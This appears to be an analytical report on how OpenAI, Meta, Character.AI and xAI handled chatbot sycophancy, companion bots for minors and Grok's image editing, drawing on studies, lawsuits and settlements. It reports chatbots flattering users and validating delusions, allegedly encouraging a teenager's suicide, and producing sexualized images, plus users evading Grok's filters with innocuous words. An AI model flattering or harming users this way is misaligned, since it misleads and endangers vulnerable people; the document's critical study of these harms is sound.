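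OpenAI could measure how many people came back each day, but it had no release test for whether ChatGPT told them the truth about their business ideas. It isn't public whether anyone's pay depended on the return rate. A target that executives watch closely can affect employees much as a link to pay would, because those who meet it gain credit and promotions.

Holmström and Milgrom suggest giving measurable and unmeasurable work to different people, so that a bonus for one doesn't draw effort from the other. OpenAI had something like this arrangement. Its Model Behavior team was responsible for tone and noticed the problem, but the people deciding on the launch then weighed the team's opinion against the usage figures. Dividing the work protected the effort that went into finding the fault but gave the people who found it no say over the release.

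After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's personality as reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking a launch on testers' judgment alone, even when the A/B tests looked good. This rule would have applied to HH had it existed in April.

OpenAI kept at least part of the promise by building the tests and publishing sycophancy results with GPT-5 in August 2025. It is much less clear whether anyone has used the power to block a launch. The company has not publicly described stopping one because a model flattered people, and its promise did not say who would decide or how an outsider could check. The testers have informal authority at most, since the executives who made the promise can take it back.

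### GPT-4o comes back

The HH update was available for only a few days, so it can't explain most of the harm that people have linked to ChatGPT's flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Cases found by reporters can't show how often this happens or how many of these people would have become ill anyway, but they do show that the problem wasn't limited to HH.

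OpenAI also had evidence that heavy use could be a warning sign. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes, so a company that measured success by hours of use would count some of its worst-off users as its greatest successes. The study doesn't prove that heavy use caused these outcomes, because loneliness may lead people to use a chatbot more.

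On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. The company removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT the same day, without advance notice. It did so partly for safety. Willison (2025) explains in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that OpenAI also wanted to replace a confusing menu of models with automatic selection by GPT-5.

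Many users were furious. Some said they relied on GPT-4o for creative work, role-play and emotional nuance. The next day Altman announced that the model would return for Plus subscribers and that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. By August 12 it was back in the menu for all paying users.

About a week before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI had publicly acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It then restored the model to the users most attached to it, but only if they were paying customers. Users on the free plan stayed with GPT-5.

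There was a reasonable case for letting people keep GPT-4o for a while. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cites, pointed out that losing a model without warning could hurt someone who relies on it for life advice. That risk would justify a few months' notice, perhaps with extra safeguards. But OpenAI set no end date and made the model's availability depend on how many people used it.

Outside experts agreed that GPT-5 was safer. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the child-safety group Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold.

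In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four people who could read OpenAI's Slack, he wrote that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

No one has reported that Turley asked for more flattery. OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement," and it could have attracted people with faster or more accurate answers. But Turley, as head of the product, had told the whole company that a safety improvement was a commercial problem, and an engineer who read his message would know that he wanted fewer complaints about that change in GPT-5.

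### Retirement at 0.1 percent

OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026, that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users about two weeks' notice. Altman had promised "plenty of notice" the previous August. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had given newer models more of the warmth that people liked in GPT-4o, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the old model each day. Outside developers could still build on GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, and some users began using it to make their own versions of the chatbot.

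The number of people who lost access is uncertain. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts it at about 100,000, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. Other reports put it near 800,000 by applying the same percentage to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's percentage describes daily choices, so it is better applied to daily users, but 100 million may be too low. Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that hundreds of millions of people a day were using ChatGPT in spring 2025, which would put the number at several hundred thousand.

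The percentage also understates GPT-4o's popularity among the people who could choose it, because only paying users had access to the model and most users don't pay. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of paying users.

Even so, OpenAI stood to lose little of its revenue. The standard subscription cost $20 a month, so if all of these people had canceled, the company would have lost about $24 million a year on the lowest count and $192 million on the highest, or somewhat more if many had the expensive Pro plan. OpenAI's yearly revenue was already in the tens of billions of dollars.

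### The erotic mode

While it was making ChatGPT less flattering, OpenAI planned to loosen its ban on erotic content. It had imposed the ban in late 2021 after trouble with two business customers. One was the app Replika, where many people fell in love with the chatbot companions they created. The other was the text game AI Dungeon, which was giving users violent sexual stories, sometimes without being asked. OpenAI's staff also worried that erotica would crowd out ChatGPT's other uses.

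In October 2025 Altman announced that verified adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. He said the company should treat adults like adults, and he had also suggested that the feature would bring growth and extra revenue. Some employees supported him on principle because they thought the ban rested on the same reasoning once used to forbid discussion of gay and transgender lives.

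OpenAI said it would ask a newly formed council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' well-being. The members, whose backgrounds included psychology and cognitive neuroscience, expressed strong reservations, but OpenAI told them it was going ahead. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, describes a January 2026 meeting at which the members, unanimous and furious, warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access the erotica. One said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach."

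OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages from their behavior, but at one point its system misclassified about 12 percent of minors as adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate could have led it to treat about 12 million of them as adults. OpenAI replied that its system performed about as well as others in the industry and that no such system would be foolproof.

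Objecting from inside the company may have been risky. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president of product policy, spoke out against the erotic mode, and OpenAI later fired her. Thubron reports in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that the company cited an allegation of sex discrimination as the reason, which Beiermeister denies. Outsiders can't tell from this account why she was fired.

OpenAI postponed the launch from December to the first quarter of 2026, then postponed it again. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that the company put the project on hold indefinitely in late March, saying it first wanted to do long-term research on sexual conversations and emotional attachment. The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

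OpenAI shelved erotic ChatGPT in March, as its advisers had wanted, but probably not because they had persuaded anyone. It had heard their objections by January and carried on, and by March it had several other reasons to stop. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reports that engineers who trained models on sexual material found it hard to keep them from producing illegal scenarios. Investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside." Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) notes that they had also watched a scandal over sexual images made with Grok, the chatbot of OpenAI's rival xAI. OpenAI was dropping other consumer projects too, and closed its video app Sora that week.

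Like the advisers, the investors objected to the erotic mode, although they were mainly worried about the company's reputation. They also estimated that OpenAI would give up little by stopping. If the mode had promised to double ChatGPT's subscriptions, they might have argued for better age checks and an earlier launch.

### How much users prefer flattery

Whether a limit on sycophancy costs a developer money depends on how strongly people prefer flattery. Researchers have tested this several times since the HH release, and the results at first seem to conflict.

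Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The final version (2026) added a third, bringing the total to 2,405. In two of the three experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had voted that they were in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply was attributed to a person or an AI. In the remaining experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in a live, eight-round conversation with a chatbot.

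The table gives the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply compared with a non-sycophantic one, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801) | Real dispute (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
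| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

In the live experiment, flattery increased people's likelihood of returning to the chatbot by about 13 percent. People liked the flattering chatbot better, which also left them surer of themselves and less willing to apologize. But Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so part of the effect may come from people's dislike of hearing that they are wrong.

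Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them, and then choose which to continue with. The sycophantic one got 54.6 percent of the choices, compared with about a third if all three had been equally attractive. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice.

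The same team randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three kinds of chatbot or to no chatbot, and those with a chatbot talked to it every other day for three weeks. The sycophantic group became more inclined than the neutral group to take personal problems to the chatbot relative to friends and family, by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 points against 5.70. Both effects were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The sycophantic group spent no less time with others.

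The strongest contrary evidence comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people a series of tasks drawn from a set of 30, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market and dividing a sum with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic, or decided without help. The ordinary chatbot was already fairly flattering, and was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the user's leaning. For the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was 59 points.

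People found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this is weaker. Advice from the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between the average choices of people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, possibly because it raised points they hadn't considered. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be about as flattering as people want.

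These results are consistent if people like some flattery but dislike too much. Cheng et al. and Ibrahim et al. found that flattery helped when they compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that offered little or no affirmation, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann started with an already sycophantic chatbot and found that more flattery hurt. The topic probably matters too, since someone describing a fight with a sister wants sympathy more than someone forecasting share prices does.

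If this is right, a developer can remove the most absurd flattery without losing business and may even gain customers. Removing the rest would hurt business more, because people seem to prefer a moderately agreeable chatbot to a neutral one. None of the experiments measured subscriptions or how often people actually came back over months. OpenAI's A/B test of HH did observe real behavior, but the published accounts don't say how much daily return increased.

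### An error corrected quickly, or a reform that waited until it was cheap

On a charitable reading, OpenAI made a mistake and fixed it. It withdrew HH within days, even though that version had done well on the company's favorite measure. It admitted that it had made the wrong decision and described the failure in detail that few companies provide. It then built the missing tests and released a safer model three months later.

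The rollback is weak evidence about OpenAI's priorities, though, because it required little sacrifice. By that Sunday people were widely mocking ChatGPT online, and a company that cared only about its reputation would also have withdrawn HH. The choice of GG is more informative, because OpenAI kept the remaining flattery rather than give up better math and coding.

August is the clearest test because safety and customer demand conflicted. OpenAI had a safer model in place and had acknowledged GPT-4o's failings, but within a day of the protests it promised to bring GPT-4o back. This supports the less charitable interpretation, that OpenAI completed the reform only once almost nobody was left to object. The eventual retirement is also consistent with that interpretation, since OpenAI had said it would watch usage and then cited low usage as a reason.

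Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI kept GPT-5 as the default for hundreds of millions of people despite complaints that it was cold, and while Turley was warning that it wasn't connecting with users. GPT-5 had other advantages, so OpenAI wasn't acting purely out of restraint, but a company that cared only about daily use would have been tempted to make GPT-4o the default again. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared their chatbot with 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend toward more sycophancy over time.

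GPT-4o's retirement in February may have had little to do with flattery. OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from ChatGPT on the same day, and nobody had accused those models of leading people into delusions. Software companies routinely drop old products when few customers use them. If that was the reason, we can't infer from the retirement whether OpenAI would enforce a limit that costs it money.

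On balance, the less charitable reading explains more of the timing, though it must allow for most users getting the safer model in August. Staff and advisers were right about HH and raised serious objections to the erotic mode, but they had no veto over either. OpenAI changed course when users or investors complained, and users did not consistently push for safety. They made the company withdraw a flattering model in April and restore one in August. A better test of the May 2025 promise would be whether OpenAI holds back a model that wins its A/B test but fails on the testers' judgment.

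## Companion chatbots for teenagers at Meta and Character.AI

When OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, it could argue that adults should choose their own chatbot, but that argument is much weaker for children. Meta and Character.AI both offered minors companion chatbots, which act as a friend, character or romantic partner. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and Character.AI is a far smaller company whose app lets people talk with invented characters. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, and Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026. Both acted after press reports, lawsuits and pressure from state governments.

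### What Meta's safety staff wanted in 2024

Most of the public evidence about Meta's decisions comes from a lawsuit that New Mexico filed in December 2023, claiming that the company had failed to protect minors from harassment by adults. The state obtained internal messages about the chatbots through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, and some became public in January 2026. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes them.

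Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote in January 2024 that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic chatbots that played characters under 18. Antigone Davis, the global safety head, agreed that staff should push to block these chatbots because they sexualized minors. Other employees wanted parents to be able to turn the chatbots off. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual conversation might become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that.

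These documents contain only other people's accounts of the views of Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. In February 2024 an employee relayed that he wanted to stop the chatbots from having explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers. Like Sinha and Davis, he also opposed letting adults use underage characters for romance. According to a summary of a meeting that month, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed," to present its policy in terms of choice and non-censorship, and to let adults have racier conversations. In March two employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls. One said that staff had "pushed hard" for an off switch, but that the leaders of Meta's generative AI group had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

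Meta accused New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, of cherry-picking documents. Its spokesman made the fair point that even this selection showed Zuckerberg ordering that explicit chatbots be kept from younger users. Meta also told Engadget that parents had long been able to see whether their teenagers were chatting with AIs on Instagram, and that it had announced further parental controls in October 2025 (*Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*). Meta did not deny in either quoted reply that Zuckerberg rejected an off switch in 2024.

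These claims rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Safety staff objected to romantic characters under 18 | Their own messages |
| Zuckerberg wanted explicit chat blocked for younger teenagers | An employee's account, which Meta endorses |
| Zuckerberg rejected parental controls | Messages between two employees |
| Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg," refused reasonable safeguards | The state's allegation, which Meta disputes |
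| Meta broke New Mexico's consumer protection law | A jury's verdict in March 2026, about its platforms generally |

Zuckerberg reportedly supported limits that would have blocked certain conversations while keeping teenagers on the product, but rejected an off switch that would have let parents remove them. That difference suggests a commercial motive, though the messages Reuters quotes include no estimate of how many users Meta would have lost. He reportedly justified his position by appealing to choice, but parental controls also give parents a choice, so that principle doesn't fully explain why he would reject them.

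The chief executive may also have been less involved than the March messages imply. The leaders of the AI group wanted the product to succeed, and citing him was an easy way to end an argument. If they overstated his position, the product group was overruling the safety staff without formal authority to do so.

### The standards that Meta's reviewers approved

In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document containing staff guidelines on what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. Under the guidelines, it was acceptable "to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." TechSpot's *44 attorneys general warn AI firms* notes that Meta's legal, policy and engineering teams had approved the document, and the Reuters report listed the company's chief ethicist among those who had signed off.

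Meta removed the passages, but its explanations were not entirely consistent. It told Reuters that the approval had been an error and that it was changing its policies. A representative told Engadget that the passages were hypothetical examples, not actual policy.

Several departments, including some whose job was to catch this kind of problem, could have objected to the document but approved it, which complicates the account of a boss overruling safety staff. The reviewers may have missed a few bad lines in a long set of rules, or they may have stopped raising objections they knew their superiors would reject, as ethics staff at other technology companies have described. The approvals don't show which happened, but they do show that a compulsory review isn't enough if the reviewers accept the product's aims.

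That month, 44 state attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies that they were "uniformly revolted" by the standards and would hold companies accountable for harming children. Meta announced its parental controls in October. In January 2026, a few weeks before the New Mexico trial, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version with those controls was ready.

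Meta thus built what its staff had reportedly asked for almost two years earlier. It presented the suspension as keeping its promise to parents, and the approaching trial may have affected the timing. Temporarily withdrawing one feature from one age group probably cost Meta little, given its 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

### Character.AI bans open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI had much less to fall back on than Meta, because companion chatbots were its whole business. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had built an earlier chatbot at Google, but executives there declined to release it, partly because of safety concerns. Google kept to that limit, but the two men, frustrated by it, left in 2021 and built a similar product on their own. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and bring the founders back.

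In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had become infatuated with a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character. She alleges that the chatbot told him it loved him, had sexual conversations with him and encouraged his suicide. Another lawsuit claims that a Character.AI chatbot told a teenager it was okay to kill his parents for limiting his screen time. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so those cases won't produce a ruling on whether the chatbots caused the harm.

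Character.AI first tried milder limits, giving minors a separate, more restricted model and letting parents see how much time their children spent on the app. On October 29, 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25, with a two-hour daily limit in the meantime. Minors could still make videos and stories with the characters. The company said it was responding to news reports and questions from regulators. The day before the announcement, two US senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

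Karandeep Anand, Character.AI's chief executive, said that minors made up less than 10 percent of the app's roughly 20 million monthly users. He told CNBC that the company was on track for annualized revenue of about $50 million by the end of the year. If minors brought in as much revenue per user as adults, the ban put less than $5 million a year at risk. The figure could be lower because teenagers are less likely to pay for a subscription, or higher because the app also sells advertising and teenagers may have spent more time on it.

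Both numbers understate what the company had already lost by protecting minors. Anand told TechCrunch that the earlier restrictions had driven away many teenagers and that he expected to lose more. The share of minors was therefore small partly because the company had been making the app less attractive to them. The reported share also depended on users giving their real ages. Anand's forecast doesn't show how many teenagers left after November, and overall traffic figures would be a poor measure of that because a companion app can gain or lose adults for many other reasons.

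Keeping minors on the platform had meanwhile become riskier for Character.AI. A lawsuit over a child's death could cost a company of its size more than a year of revenue from all its teenage users, while Meta could pay such a claim out of a day's income. This may help explain why Character.AI adopted a ban with no announced end, while Meta only suspended its characters until it could add parental controls. Much less is public about Character.AI's internal debates than about Meta's, so it isn't clear who proposed the ban or how long executives had resisted it.

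### Facebook's earlier refusals

Meta's safety staff had lost similar arguments before the company had any companion chatbots. In January 2018 Facebook, as Meta was then called, began ranking posts by how much interaction they were likely to provoke among friends and family. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz described the scoring in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead.* (Wall Street Journal, 2021). A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment thirty. A post with 10 likes and 10 long, furious comments therefore scored 310 points, compared with 100 for a post with 100 likes.

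Facebook's own researchers warned that publishers and political parties were making their posts angrier to suit the new system. In the spring of 2020, the company stopped boosting posts about politics and health based on how widely it expected people to reshare them. That April, Anna Stepanov, who led work on the problem, suggested extending the change to other subjects. According to her notes, Zuckerberg was unwilling to do so if it would materially reduce the interactions that Facebook was trying to increase.

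Zuckerberg had evidently accepted the principle, since he had allowed the same change for politics and health, but he reportedly objected to the downsides of applying it everywhere. Facebook said its ranking system was not the cause of the world's divisions, and in 2021 it began to reduce the weight of some of these signals for political posts.

Facebook made another fix in September 2020, when it stopped counting the angry emoji in its rankings. It had once given the emoji five times the weight of a like. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, by Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of the Washington Post (2021), reports that users then saw less misinformation and violent content and were no less active. Managers who assume that every safety measure reduces engagement may therefore reject some that wouldn't.

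More recent evidence came out in August 2026, when California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland on behalf of 29 states. The states claimed that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children and had hidden the risks. George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, told jurors that the company had forbidden his team to make safety settings the default for teenagers. The Los Angeles Times' *What Meta’s $17-billion settlement revealed about the harms of social media* reports that managers feared teenagers would spend less time on the app, though the project seems to have been intended to reduce that time. Meta denies the states' allegations, and the trial ended before the jury could decide whether to believe Volichenko.

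Defaults matter because few people change their settings. An internal document showed that 1.8 percent of teenagers used Instagram's optional "Take a Break" feature, according to the National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026). If such a feature cut a teenager's time on the app by 20 percent, 1.8 percent adoption would reduce total teenage use by about 0.4 percent. Turning it on by default would reduce total use by 18 percent if 90 percent of teenagers left it on. A company can therefore advertise an optional safety tool while losing almost no usage, and its staff will meet resistance only when they ask to turn it on for everyone.

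The trial also showed how information about harm can fail to reach the people who make decisions. In a 2023 chat, Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, complained that company lawyers had removed statistics on teenagers' exposure to suicide and self-injury content from a presentation to senior executives. The lawyers worried that the executives might later have to testify about the statistics. Fogu thought the numbers "could change the outcome of the discussion." The risk of a lawsuit, which normally encourages a company to prevent harm, apparently led the lawyers to keep executives from learning about it.

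### Verdict in New Mexico, settlement in Oakland

New Mexico's case had gone to a jury before the Oakland trial began. The state's investigators had created a profile for a fictional 13-year-old girl, and adults soon flooded it with images and solicitations. Gioino (2026) reports in *Meta's threat to quit New Mexico* that a Santa Fe jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act in March 2026 and imposed the maximum penalty, $375 million. Jurors had seen employees' estimate that Zuckerberg's decision to encrypt Facebook Messenger by default would affect Meta's ability to detect and report about 7.5 million cases of child sexual abuse material. Encryption also protects users' privacy, so that decision is weaker evidence that Meta put revenue before safety.

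Torrez then asked a judge to order changes to the platforms. He wanted a ban on autoplay and infinite scroll for minors, a limit of 90 hours a month, and a court-appointed monitor whom Meta's employees could contact in confidence. Meta called the demands technically impractical and said it might have to withdraw Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp from New Mexico. It had not done so when the court ruled in August. The court ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and imposed the 90-hour limit.

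Three weeks later, days into the Oakland trial, Meta settled with most of the other states. State officials announced the agreement as subject to court approval, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved it the same day, August 26, after questioning lawyers about its details (Atkins (2026), in *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

Press reports put the settlement at anywhere from $12 billion to $18 billion, mainly because nearly a third of the money depends on what Meta's rivals do. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) added up the payments listed in the agreement:

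| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed installments over ten years | $11.66 billion |
| Separate claims over Facebook users' data | $0.46 billion |
| States' legal costs | $0.08 billion |
| **Minimum** | **$12.19 billion** |
| Further installments if rivals take part | $5.02 billion |
| **Maximum** | **$17.21 billion** |

The components don't add up exactly because of rounding. Meta's own figure of about $18 billion includes a separate agreement with Texas, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Even the maximum comes to about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue. New Mexico, which went to trial, will collect $942 million if its two awards survive any appeal. New Jersey has more than four times as many people but can get at most about $752 million from the settlement.

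The product changes may cost Meta more than the payments do. By late February 2027, it must block teenagers in the participating states from using Facebook and Instagram for more than two hours a day in total, or at any time between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent relaxes these defaults. Teenagers also lose notifications at night and during school hours, and can no longer see like counts. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count toward the two hours, so Meta could still keep teenagers on its apps by steering them toward long videos, although it is not allowed to suggest one at the moment a teenager reaches the limit.

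Meta and a committee of states will jointly choose an independent auditor to check compliance. Meta must give the auditor access to its staff, systems and internal data, and must prepare a plan, subject to the auditor's approval, to correct any serious gap. The auditor reports yearly, publishes a summary and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. Swift (2026), in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*, notes that former Meta insiders consider the auditor one of the most important terms and that New Mexico did not obtain one in court. Torrez complains that the settlement omits protections his state had already won (Gioino (2026), in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*).

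The auditor has much more power than Meta's safety staff had. Zuckerberg can't dismiss the auditor or reverse the two-hour limit on his own, because both are terms of a federal court judgment. But Meta may withhold documents covered by attorney-client privilege, and Fogu's complaint shows how much Meta's lawyers can influence what the company writes down. The audit also doesn't cover the ban on misleading statements about safety features. The first public summary isn't due until late 2027 at the earliest, so nobody can yet say how well the arrangement works.

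Ari Cohn, a lawyer at the advocacy group Tech Freedom, told the Los Angeles Times that the states had coerced Meta into limits on speech that no legislature could lawfully impose. Meta did agree under heavy pressure. It had told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, although legal experts thought that very unlikely, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial*. If courts agreed with Cohn, states would find it harder to obtain similar limits from other companies.

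The settlement does little about AI companions. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, lists terms that concern Facebook and Instagram as social media, and none restricts what a chatbot may say to a minor. If Meta brings its AI characters back for teenagers and counts those conversations as messaging, they could also fall outside the daily limit. The states kept the right to bring claims from certain other investigations of Meta, but they listed those investigations in a letter that is not attached to the agreement, so it is unclear whether any of them concern chatbots.

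### The cost of acting alone

In its opening statement at the Oakland trial, Meta said such changes were commercially unviable and technically unworkable. Days later it agreed to make them and published an open letter urging TikTok and YouTube to do the same. Meta could evidently afford the changes but had not been willing to make them voluntarily.

Several terms depend on whether Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept equivalent limits. If all three do, the daily limit would fall to one hour on each of Meta's apps and two hours in total across them, and the night block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Both limits would last ten years rather than five. Meta would owe the additional $5.02 billion only if its most profitable rivals had to make comparable payments too. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) interprets this as a way to reduce Meta's competitive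 disadvantage if the others refuse.

A simple example shows how much rivals can matter. One teenager spends three hours a day on Instagram and one on TikTok, and another does the reverse. An app with a limit cuts its users off after two hours a day, and they move half of the lost time to the other app.

| | No limits | Only Instagram has a limit | Both have a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total hours on Instagram | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
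| Total hours on TikTok | 4 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Instagram's share of the total | 50% | 40% | 50% |

If only Instagram sets a limit, it loses an hour and TikTok gains half an hour. If both apps set limits, Instagram loses only half an hour, because it picks up some of the time that the other teenager can no longer spend on TikTok. In this example, competition accounts for half of Instagram's loss. Instagram would lose the other half even if every rival set a limit, because teenagers would spend less time on social media, which is the purpose of the limit. A company that says it would gladly act if its competitors did is leaving out that part of the loss.

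The real proportions are unknown, and the settlement doesn't reveal them. Its terms show that Meta would accept a two-hour limit even if its rivals didn't, but agreed to one hour per app only if they did too. But the terms were negotiated, and the states had their own reasons to want them. The states collect an additional $5 billion only if Meta's competitors sign up, so they have a strong incentive to pursue those companies. Meta gets regulators who will try to impose the same restrictions on TikTok and YouTube.

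Its open letter is hard to interpret for the same reason. If the rivals joined, Meta would face tighter limits and might owe billions more, so a sincere appeal would imply that it values equal treatment very highly. If Meta expected them to refuse, it could expect to look responsible without taking on those limits or payments. AEI's *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* points out that the company presented its appeal as a way to give teenagers consistent protection, although matching limits would also reduce its competitive disadvantage.

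Another clause could weaken the limits by requiring a participating state to relax Meta's terms if it later gives Snap, TikTok or YouTube an easier deal on time limits, age checks or audits. The limits therefore depend partly on how firmly the states negotiate with those companies, which have promised nothing so far.

Character.AI set no such conditions when it banned open-ended chat for minors, even though teenagers could easily move to another companion app. It had relatively few minors left to lose and faced several lawsuits, so a company that earns a large share of its income from minors might not do the same. Still, the ban shows that a firm can act before its rivals do if keeping a group of customers becomes expensive enough.

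Chatbot makers may soon face more of that pressure. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said on the day of the settlement that AI chatbots "pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*). For now, the agreement does not count products that are mainly AI chatbots among the rivals that must adopt the same limits. So even if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all sign, a teenager who has used up two hours on Instagram can switch to another company's companion chatbot.

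## Grok's image editing and the role of outside regulators

Meta accepted a time limit for teenagers only after dozens of states had sued it. Governments moved much faster against Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, when people began using it to undress women and children in photographs. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted Musk's social network, X, within two weeks of the release of a new image-editing button. xAI and X then restricted the feature in several steps.

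### A new button and millions of images

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) gives the fullest chronology. It reports the findings of an investigation in which both companies answered questions. From about April 2025, anyone on X could tag the @Grok account under a photograph and ask for a change, and the account posted the result publicly in the same thread. People could also use Grok in a private chat on X or in a separate app and website. On December 23 and 24, 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including ones other people had posted.

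xAI says that "adversarial users" then got around its safeguards by using innocent-looking words such as "floss," and that it learned of the problem on December 28. Three days later Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and requests soared. On January 6 X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that four days of heavy traffic had produced the highest engagement in the company's history. He didn't mention the images, according to a news article in a hearing record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026).

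The New York Times and two nonprofits, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and AI Forensics, estimated how many images Grok produced.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | Nine days | Sexualized images of women on X | At least 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 to January 8 | Sexualized images of anyone | About 3 million, including more than 23,000 of children |
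| AI Forensics | December 25 to January 1 | Share of about 20,000 Grok images with people in minimal attire | 53 percent |

The center classified a sample of images, judged about 65 percent of them sexualized, and extrapolated to everything Grok had posted. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok and used Google's Gemini model to estimate the ages of the people shown. About 2 percent looked 18 or younger. The two totals come to roughly 8,000 and 11,000 images an hour, and another estimate cited by the commissioner was above 6,000, so all three are of the same order of magnitude. They don't show how many images were of real people who hadn't consented.

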